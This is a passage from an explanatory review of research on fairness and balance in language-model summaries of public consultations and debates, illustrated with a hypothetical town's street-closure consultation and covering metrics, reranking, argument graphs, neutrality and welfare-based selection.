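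A town can avoid this effect by removing names and demographic details before the model reads the answers. It can't remove a detail that is itself the argument, as in "I use a wheelchair and my taxi has to stop at my door". Removing details also wouldn't eliminate every difference. Even without the label, Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries were still further in meaning from Black men's interviews than from anyone else's, although differences in the stories could also explain that.

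### Summarizing each side separately

Researchers can test for equal treatment by having a model summarize each side separately and comparing the results. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) introduces PoliSum, a benchmark built from about 900 issues of The Flip Side, a publication that collects US opinion pieces from the left and right. The model gets about ten passages, mixed together, and writes one sentence on the left's position and one on the right's. It has to work out which side each passage is on and keep each side's arguments out of the other's summary.

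Political science students rated a sample of summaries on how well they captured five things: each side's stance, what it was about, how strongly the side held it, the reasons for it, and how far the passages agreed with one another. GPT-4o, the best of the three models they rated, beat The Flip Side's own summaries on all five. The gap was widest for reasons, but GPT-4o's sentences were also twice as long.

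All 11 models in the benchmark took more from passages near the start. They also took less from passages with very many or very few emotionally charged words. The Flip Side's human-written summaries did this too, but to a lesser extent. A summary may therefore leave out a furious letter's argument as well as its tone.

Comparing the two sides requires a metric that treats them alike, and Deas and McKeown found signs that common ones don't. AlignScore estimates, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well the source supports a summary. The researchers saw no noticeable errors in a pair of summaries about the attorney general's testimony to Congress, yet the left's summary scored 0.8 and the right's 94.4. Over the whole dataset, GPT-4o averaged 41 for the left and 52 for the right. Two other metrics, which compare a summary with The Flip Side's version, mostly gave the left higher scores. A town that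 relied on one of these scores could therefore change a summary that was already fair.

### Testing the metrics on planted errors

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, checked such metrics on summaries whose quality they already knew. Annotators highlighted the main arguments in 50 PoliSum articles, each a set of passages from one side, and a model rewrote the highlights as short key points. The researchers then assembled 370 summaries from these points, deliberately leaving some out and adding wrong ones. The wrong points came from the other side or reversed the meaning of a real one. If an article has K key points and the summary contains g of them plus b wrong ones:

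coverage = g / K

faithfulness = g / (g + b)

The street's opponents make three points, about parking, taxis and caregivers. A summary that mentions only parking has a coverage of 1/3 and a faithfulness of 1. Another summary mentions parking and taxis, but also says that opponents want less noise and think caregivers would manage, which they didn't say. It has a coverage of 2/3 and a faithfulness of 1/2.

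The table shows how well some of the metrics tracked the true scores and how often they picked the better of two summaries of the same article. The model judge here is Mistral 7B, a small open model.

| Metric | Rank correlation with the truth | Better summary picked |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | | |
| Model judge | 0.71 | 74% |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 82% |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.47 | 78% |
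| BLEURT | 0.09 | 53% |
| **Faithfulness** | | |
| Model judge | 0.71 | 54% |
| AlignScore | 0.65 | 77% |
| MiniCheck | 0.58 | 75% |
| SummaC | −0.02 | 32% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that metrics based on language models beat the traditional ones. This holds for the correlations, but BERTScore and ROUGE-L did at least as well as the language-model judge at picking the summary with better coverage. The judge scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it must often give both summaries the same score, and the test probably counts a tie as a failure. This would also explain why the judge picked the better summary only slightly more often than chance, even though its faithfulness scores correlated so well with the truth.

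AlignScore's good result doesn't rule out the political bias that Deas and McKeown suspected. Each comparison is between two summaries of the same article, so a metric could score the better one higher every time and still give consistently lower scores to summaries of articles from the left. The planted errors were also obvious, and a metric that detects a reversed claim may miss a subtler change, such as "parking by the door" becoming "parking nearby".

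### Nine drafts instead of one

Ri and colleagues then used model judges to improve the summaries. Their reranking method has Llama 3.1 8B write nine drafts, has another model score each for coverage and faithfulness, and keeps the best. They also trained Llama to write more like its high-scoring drafts and less like its low-scoring ones. They compared these methods with a single prompt, with Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its draft three times, and with a debate among three copies of the model.

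Political science students counted the key points in the results. These are the averages per summary:

| Method | Key points included | Key points left out | Unsupported points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Self-Refine | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on reranked drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

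Self-criticism and debate barely helped, and adding agents to the debate raised coverage but not faithfulness. Reranking did better, but the evidence for its gain is weaker than for the gain from training, because it beat a single prompt by only 0.2 key points in a study with 75 annotations per method and large differences between summaries.

Even the best method left out more points than it included, largely because each summary had to be a single sentence. A town could allow longer summaries and still use reranking, which needs no training and only a few extra calls to a model. But reranking, like the Habermas Machine's voting rule, can't add a point that every draft omits.

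### Which reasons survive

Counting key points separates omissions from errors, which is useful because they need different fixes. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) does this for long documents by breaking each important argument into simple facts, which a model judge marks as present, missing or wrong. In 1,049 legal opinions, sentences with arguments made up less than 8% of the text but two thirds of the human-written summaries. The best of eight open models scored 0.73 for covering those arguments, and the human summaries scored 0.98. In 40 scientific articles, where most sentences belong to an argument, the best model scored about as well as people did.

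Some consultation letters resemble the legal opinions. A resident may write two pages about forty years on the street and one line about why they oppose the closure. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) tested a simple remedy, a prompt that makes the model list each issue, its reasoning and its conclusion before writing the summary. The prompt raised the score of the smallest model tested from 0.41 to 0.58 and that of the largest from 0.66 to 0.70. Training on 1,000 summaries by a larger model raised the two scores to 0.62 and 0.78.

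### A debate as a graph

A summary can include plenty of arguments and still misrepresent how they relate to one another. To check this, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, draw one graph for a debate and another for its summary. Each argument in a graph supports or attacks a proposal or another argument. Proposals start with a strength of 0.5 and arguments with 0.2. The software then combines the strengths of everything that supports a given point, and separately of everything that attacks it. Two strengths a and b combine to:

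a + b − ab

If a point starts at v, its supporters combine to s and its attackers to t, its final strength is:

v + (1 − v)(s − t) if s is larger than t

v − v(t − s) otherwise

Suppose the debate about the street has one proposal, to close it to cars, and four arguments:

- Traffic is noisy (supports the closure).
- Disabled residents need parking by the door (attacks the closure).
- Adapted taxis have to stop in the street (attacks the closure).
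- Disabled residents could have permits to drive in (attacks the parking argument).

The reply about permits weakens the parking argument from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. Parking and taxis then combine to 0.16 + 0.2 − 0.032 = 0.328, compared with 0.2 for noise. The closure scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.128 = 0.44, which is below 0.5 and so counts as net opposition.

If a summary leaves out the taxis, the attack falls to 0.16 and the closure rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. The summary shows net support, although everything in it is true. It fails the researchers' balance check, which tests whether each proposal stays on the same side of 0.5, but passes another check that allows a change in strength of up to 0.1.

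Cunningham and colleagues applied these checks to two European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet's summaries kept the balance for 26% of the proposals in one debate and 53% in the other. The smaller Claude Haiku's summaries kept it for 19% and 47%. All four summaries had BERTScores between 0.82 and 0.84, so the metric hardly distinguished them.

Haiku's summaries tended to leave out opposing arguments. One proposal in the second debate, to continue a program for better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the debate and 0.89 in Haiku's summary, where the software found three supporting arguments and one attack. The proposal had a strength of 0.54 in Sonnet's summary, which had five supporting arguments and six attacks.

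Part of the measured distortion comes from the formula, though. Combined strengths can't exceed 1, so in a long debate both sides approach that limit and almost any proposal looks evenly contested. With 40 arguments for a proposal, 20 against and no replies, its strength is 0.51. A summary that keeps the same ratio, with four for and two against, gives 0.62 and fails the 0.1 check. The share of arguments in favor doesn't have this problem. In the second debate it averaged 50% per proposal, close to the 52% in Sonnet's summary but well below the 65% in Haiku's.

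The graphs also depend on how accurately Claude Haiku labeled the links. It matched human coders on 68% of test pairs, while the coders agreed with each other on 77%. The only attack it found in its own summary on better regulation was a complaint that the whole report favored large companies, which has little to do with that program.

For a consultation, the graph would also need to include how many people made each argument. It gives an argument the same starting strength whether one resident or 60 made it, unless the town enters every repetition separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the starting strength could depend on how often people made the argument, but they haven't tested this.

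### When one side has more support or better evidence

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality using two sides' average approval of a text, s₁ and s₂, regardless of how many people are on each side. The definition excludes any text if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral text is the remaining one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. If 60 residents want the street closed and 25 want it kept open, a neutral summary would therefore treat the two sides as equals, though it isn't obvious that it should.

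In a test of this, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 disputed issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side had an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one. Answers that argued only for the rater's own side got 0.74 and 0.75, so balance usually lowered approval only slightly. On abortion, however, balance lowered conservatives' approval by 26%, and one participant objected that school vouchers don't have two sides.

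Stray and colleagues defend equal approval mainly as a way to keep both sides' trust. Equal care also matters in a consultation because wheelchair users, for example, will be outnumbered on almost any street, and a council can't weigh their objection properly unless it reads the best version of it.

But two equally long paragraphs also suggest that the town is evenly divided, and the larger side could fairly complain that the summary hid its majority. Stray and colleagues accept that approval in proportion to each side's size may sometimes be preferable. The summary would solve most of the problem by stating the numbers first and then explaining each side's reasons with equal care.

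Neutrality is harder when the evidence is unequal. Suppose several opponents write that fire engines couldn't enter the closed street, but the fire service has confirmed that they could. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn that presenting opposing views as equals can make a weak claim look credible, and that strict neutrality may require a system to include misinformation. They argue that complete neutrality is impossible, partly because staying silent favors whichever side is already stronger, but that systems can be more or less neutral. On this view, a town that repeats the fire engine claim without comment helps the opponents.

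A consultation summary is supposed to report what people think, which is the case against correcting them. A model or official that filters answers by the quality of their evidence can also filter out unwelcome opinions, and nobody who reads only the summary would notice. Much of the dispute isn't factual, since no measurement can settle how much inconvenience a given amount of quiet is worth. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues of this kind, so their results don't show whether people would still approve of a text that corrected them.

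The town could report the worry about fire engines as a worry and put the fire service's answer in a separate note with its source. It would have to check the supporters' claims about noise in the same way, because a note that corrected only one side would be slanted even if everything in it were true.

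## Where the criteria conflict

Suppose the council will read only five sentences about the 100 answers, and each sentence can make only one point. As in the Equal Coverage example, all 60 supporters mention noise, and 30 of them also mention evenings outdoors. Of the 25 opponents, 10 mention parking, 8 mention taxis and 7 mention caregivers. Three of the 15 residents who want a trial also want the results published.

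This time, a person's coverage is the share of their own points that appear in the summary. A sentence about noise fully covers the 30 supporters who mentioned nothing else and half covers the other 30, so the group's average rises to 0.75. Each further sentence adds this much to a group's average:

| Group | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 supporters | 0.75 (noise) | 0.25 (evenings) | 0 |
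| 25 opponents | 0.40 (parking) | 0.32 (taxis) | 0.28 (caregivers) |
| 15 for a trial | 0.90 (trial) | 0.10 (results) | 0 |

The town could aim for the highest average over all residents, for the best result for the worst-covered group, or for space in proportion to support. Each aim produces a different summary:

| Aim | Sentences per group | Supporters | Opponents | Trial first | All residents |
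|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 2, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.915 |
| Best for the worst-covered group | 1, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.835 |
| Proportional space | 3, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.835 |

The summary with the highest average coverage leaves out caregivers, so seven people find nothing they wrote in it. Replacing evenings outdoors with caregivers raises the lowest group's coverage only from 0.72 to 0.75, while the 30 supporters of evenings outdoors lose half of their content and the average falls by 0.08. That seems a poor tradeoff, but it leaves nobody with zero coverage.

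Proportional space does worst here. The supporters' third sentence adds nothing new, while 15 of the 25 opponents go unmentioned. This summary is also the least informative, with four distinct points instead of five. Its advantage is that readers can see which position has the most support.

How the criteria conflict depends on the length of the summary. With three sentences, leaving out all 25 opponents would give the highest average, while proportional rounding would leave out the 15 people who want a trial. With six sentences, the first two aims lead to the same summary (2, 3, 1), but proportional rounding still gives the opponents only one sentence.

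### Representative or ready to use

A text that many people recognize as their own may be too vague for a policymaker to act on. *Habermolt* tested this by comparing ten ways to turn the opinions in a discussion into one statement. The methods fall into four families:

- **Single draft.** One call to a model reads all the opinions and writes the statement. The three versions differ only in their prompts.
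- **The live platform.** Agents write candidate statements and rank them over several weeks. One version picks the winner with the Schulze method, and the other with Bradley–Terry, which estimates each statement's strength from the same rankings.
- **Candidates from one model.** A model writes 15 statements, and the agents only rank them.
- **Candidates based on each user's view.** Agents take turns proposing statements that start from their own user's opinion, and one of three selection rules picks the winner.

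Two model judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results for ten discussions. For representativeness, a judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a plain single draft. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and only consistent choices counted. The score is the share of these choices that favored the method, so the plain draft gets 0.50 by definition. For actionability, the judges rated each statement from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (text that reads like legislation). "The street should be quiet and open to everyone" would score 1. A statement that the council must close the street for six months and issue permits to disabled residents within 30 days would score about 4.

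| Method | Representativeness, GPT | Representativeness, Claude | Actionability, GPT | Actionability, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft, plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single draft, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Live platform, Schulze | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Live platform, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model's candidates, ranked by agents | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
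| Candidates based on users' views, ranked by agents | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The researchers conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. Both judges scored the live platform highest for representativeness and the specific draft highest for actionability. But the researchers also write that agents don't recognize the specific draft as theirs, and only the GPT judge's scores support this. Under the Claude judge, the specific draft beat the plain one 87% of the time and came within 0.06 of the live platform on representativeness, with almost twice the actionability. That gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only ten discussions.

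The other methods don't show a trade-off either. Across all ten methods, the correlation between the two scores is −0.02 under the GPT judge and 0.44 under the Claude judge. The evidence for a general conflict therefore comes mostly from one method and one judge. Neither judge is a user, and both scored using profiles and opinions that the agents had written, which may not have represented the users well.

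The live platform may also be ahead partly because its agents had weeks to add and rank statements, while the other methods had much less time. The model that wrote 15 candidates was instructed to appeal to different coalitions, so it isn't surprising that few suited everyone.

A more serious conflict might be between actionability and faithfulness. The prompt for the specific draft requires the draft to say who should do what by when. If nobody in the discussion mentioned a deadline, the model has to invent one, which raises the actionability score. For example, none of the 100 residents proposed the 30-day deadline for the permits.

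### The average or the least satisfied person

A town that wants one statement can choose the one with the highest average approval or the one that its least satisfied resident dislikes least. The Habermas Machine's forerunner used a formula that runs from one aim to the other. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) notes that Nash welfare, the geometric mean, lies between them:

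Nash welfare = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

If any u is zero, the product is zero, so a high average can't make up for a person who gets nothing. But the town still has to decide whether to count groups or residents. If each u is the coverage of one of the three groups in the five-sentence example, Nash welfare favors the summary that is best for the worst-covered group. If each resident has a separate u, equal to their group's coverage, it favors the summary with the highest average, because the 60 supporters then contribute 60 factors to the product.

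Bakker and colleagues used predicted ratings to choose statements by each of the three aims, but the statements chosen for an aim did not reliably score better on it than the others did. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of the intended one. Statements chosen for their predicted average rating had higher minimum ratings than statements chosen for their predicted minimum.

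The researchers suggest that aiming for the average already helped dissenters. Prediction errors may also have contributed. If five predictions are each typically off by one point, and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only about 0.45. Using the lowest prediction doesn't average out errors in this way, and that prediction may be the lowest only because of its error. In the study's main tests, everyone in the group was also on the same side about half the time, and in those cases the three aims would mostly lead to the same statement. The result therefore doesn't show that the choice of aim is unimportant in a divided town.

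*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* takes the least satisfied person into account while the model is still writing. Its beam search builds a statement a piece at a time and keeps the few partial versions that best fit the person they fit worst. It measures fit by perplexity, which is low when a model that has read person i's opinion finds the statement's words w₁, …, w_L predictable:

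perplexityᵢ = exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log pᵢ(wₜ))

The group's score is the highest perplexity among its members, so lower is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine data, beam search scored 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine. Beam search's lead was much less secure in a second test, where Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and three models scored them. GPT-4.1 ranked six statements on each person's behalf, and the last column gives the worst rank in the group, averaged over the runs.

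| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search clearly beat the best of five drafts when Gemma scored its own output, but lost when Llama did the scoring. Generating 50 drafts and keeping the one that scored highest for the least satisfied person worked at least as well on every measure.

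Choosing statements for low perplexity may also favor bland writing. In a single run on 41 opinions from Bowling Green, the beam search statement had a perplexity of 3.29 and the Habermas Machine's had 14.08. The beam search statement calls for affordable housing, better roads and a community that welcomes everyone, which is easier to predict from almost anybody's opinion. It leaves out high-speed internet, traffic cameras, arts education and renters' rights, all of which the Habermas Machine's statement mentions.

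The study compares maximizing the average with a fairer aim, but only in a simulation with invented preferences. It considers lotteries that choose which statement to publish. A group can object to a lottery if its members would do better with a lottery of their own that had only their share of the probability. If each resident values a statement of their own position at 1 and any other at 0, always publishing "close the street" gives the highest average but leaves the 25 opponents with nothing. They can object, because a quarter of the probability would give them 0.25. The lottery with the highest Nash welfare publishes the three positions with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and no group can object to it. In the simulation, objections to the average-maximizing choice became much stronger as preferences grew more polarized, while no group could ever object to the Nash lottery.

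A council wouldn't want a 15% chance of reading only about the trial. A slate with proportional guarantees gives each position its share without random selection.

The town also needs the right data to make this choice. In an example from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), one text is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two texts have the same average, but the first has higher Nash welfare. If people say only which text they prefer, the vote is tied and doesn't show this difference, but asking everyone to rate both texts would.

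### What fairness costs in quality

Li and colleagues compared prompting for fairness with training for it, and measured both fairness and quality. In the table, the fairness columns show how much the Equal Coverage score (×100) improved. The relevance columns show the percentage of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the new summary, minus the percentage in which it preferred the original model's.

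| Model | Fairness gain, prompt | Fairness gain, training | Relevance, prompt | Relevance, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.61 | −19 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 1.08 | −6 | +5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.96 | −51 | +16 |

Training improved fairness about two to three times as much as prompting did, with no loss of relevance. The loss under prompting therefore seems to come from how these small models responded to the prompt rather than from fairness itself. The judge was also a small model, and the summaries were only 50 words long, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current models.

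In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues found another drawback of prompting. Their instructions to reduce political bias made summaries from all three model families mention fewer of the people, places and organizations in the source. If a town asked for balance, the summary might leave out the name of a disability group that wrote in. They also tested an alternative, in which the largest model in each family picked the fairest of several finished summaries. With this method, Llama's summaries treated political sides more equally without getting much worse on other measures, Gemma's got worse on most measures, and Qwen's hardly changed.

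The early evidence is mixed as well. Dash and colleagues scored eight programs by word overlap with summaries compiled by people. For tweets about the drug Claritin, the program that exactly matched the 62–38 split between women and men came fourth. In all three datasets, the programs with the highest overlap under-represented some group. But the human summaries may have been unbalanced too, in which case a program would lose points for being fairer than they were.

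Some researchers combine quality and fairness into one number. *Fair Summarization* (2024) uses this formula, where Q is quality, F is fairness and α is the weight on fairness:

score = (1 − α) × Q + α × F

The paper's fairness-based method for selecting text still beat most competing programs when fairness had a weight (α) of only 0.16, which suggests that the method gave up little quality. But the combined score would hide the trade-off between quality and fairness from a town that used it as a target. With α = 0.5, a summary that scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for fairness ties with one that scores 0.6 for both.

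### Conflicts that a better method can remove

Part of the conflict in the five-sentence example comes from allowing only one point per sentence. "Opponents need parking by the door, room for taxis and access for caregivers" covers all 25 opponents, which leaves enough sentences to cover everyone else fully. A list like this stops working when there are hundreds of points, but poor writing or selection can waste space even when there are far fewer. In the Canadian audit, extracts covered participants better than the official summaries did, without being longer.

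Better selection can also help with proportionality and range. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, looked at systems that search a large collection of reviews and answer a question from the few they retrieve. Ordinary search picks the reviews most similar to the question. WARP picks a set whose mix of positive and negative opinions matches the whole collection. For comparison, a method called DPP picks as varied a set of opinions as possible. Five model judges compared the resulting answers with those from ordinary search on 156 questions. In one round, they chose the answer whose emphasis better matched the true mix of opinion, and in the other, the answer that covered more viewpoints. These are the shares of questions that each method won:

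| Selection | Reviews used | Emphasis matches the mix | More viewpoints covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP | 5 | 34% | 38% |
| DPP | 5 | 26% | 35% |
| WARP | 10 | 30% | 27% |
| DPP | 10 | 24% | 25% |

Matching the proportions didn't reduce the range of views, and WARP's answers were about as informative as DPP's or slightly more so. Many of the remaining comparisons were ties. The researchers chose only topics where at least 10% of the opinions were in the minority, so the test provides little evidence about views that one person in 100 holds.

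A small set of varied reviews is often close to a proportional sample, but a larger set can be varied and still have the wrong mix of opinions. When the judges considered fairness in general, a method that picked reviews with different content won 39 comparisons and lost 8 with five reviews, but won 5 and lost 12 with 20. With 20 reviews, WARP won 27 and lost 5.

A fair share of a summary can mean equal space for each position or space in proportion to its support. When support is uneven, no method or extra space can satisfy both definitions. For example, if 60% of participants support a proposal, the supporters can't have 60% of the text while each of three positions has a third. The Habermas Machine's critiques gave minorities more than their proportional weight, which is a success if positions should get equal space but a distortion if space should match support.

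### Partial remedies

Publishing a separate summary of each position means that the positions don't have to share space. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated journalism, writes one summary of the views of people who agree, another of the views of those who disagree, and a merged version. The merged text scored slightly lower for fluency in the writing checker Grammarly, which doesn't measure whether the text kept either side's arguments. For the street, the town could publish a short paragraph for each position. The main risk is that a busy councilor will read only the first.

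Stating the counts also saves space. From "Sixty residents want relief from noise," readers can see how much support the closure has, so the summary doesn't need to give supporters extra sentences to show it. The town can then give each group space according to how much it has to say. Counts are harder to add to a consensus statement, because its signatories may have endorsed it for different reasons.

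When a short summary links to the original answers, readers can still find the detail it leaves out. But a link can make a summary sentence look better supported than it is. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), raters mark a source sentence as support if it backs some or all of a summary sentence, so a letter that mentions only parking would count as support for a sentence about parking, taxis and caregivers. It would be safer to link each point to the letters that support it, and each group's count to all of that group's answers. A reader could then find the seven letters about caregivers even if the summary left them out.

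*Habermolt* suggests handling the conflict between representativeness and actionability by choosing a widely supported statement first and then having a model make it more specific. The researchers haven't tested this. A rewrite could turn "keep access for disabled residents" into "allow permit holders to drive in before 10 a.m.", which some people who endorsed the first version would reject. The town should therefore mark every added detail as a proposal and ask residents to vote again on the new text.
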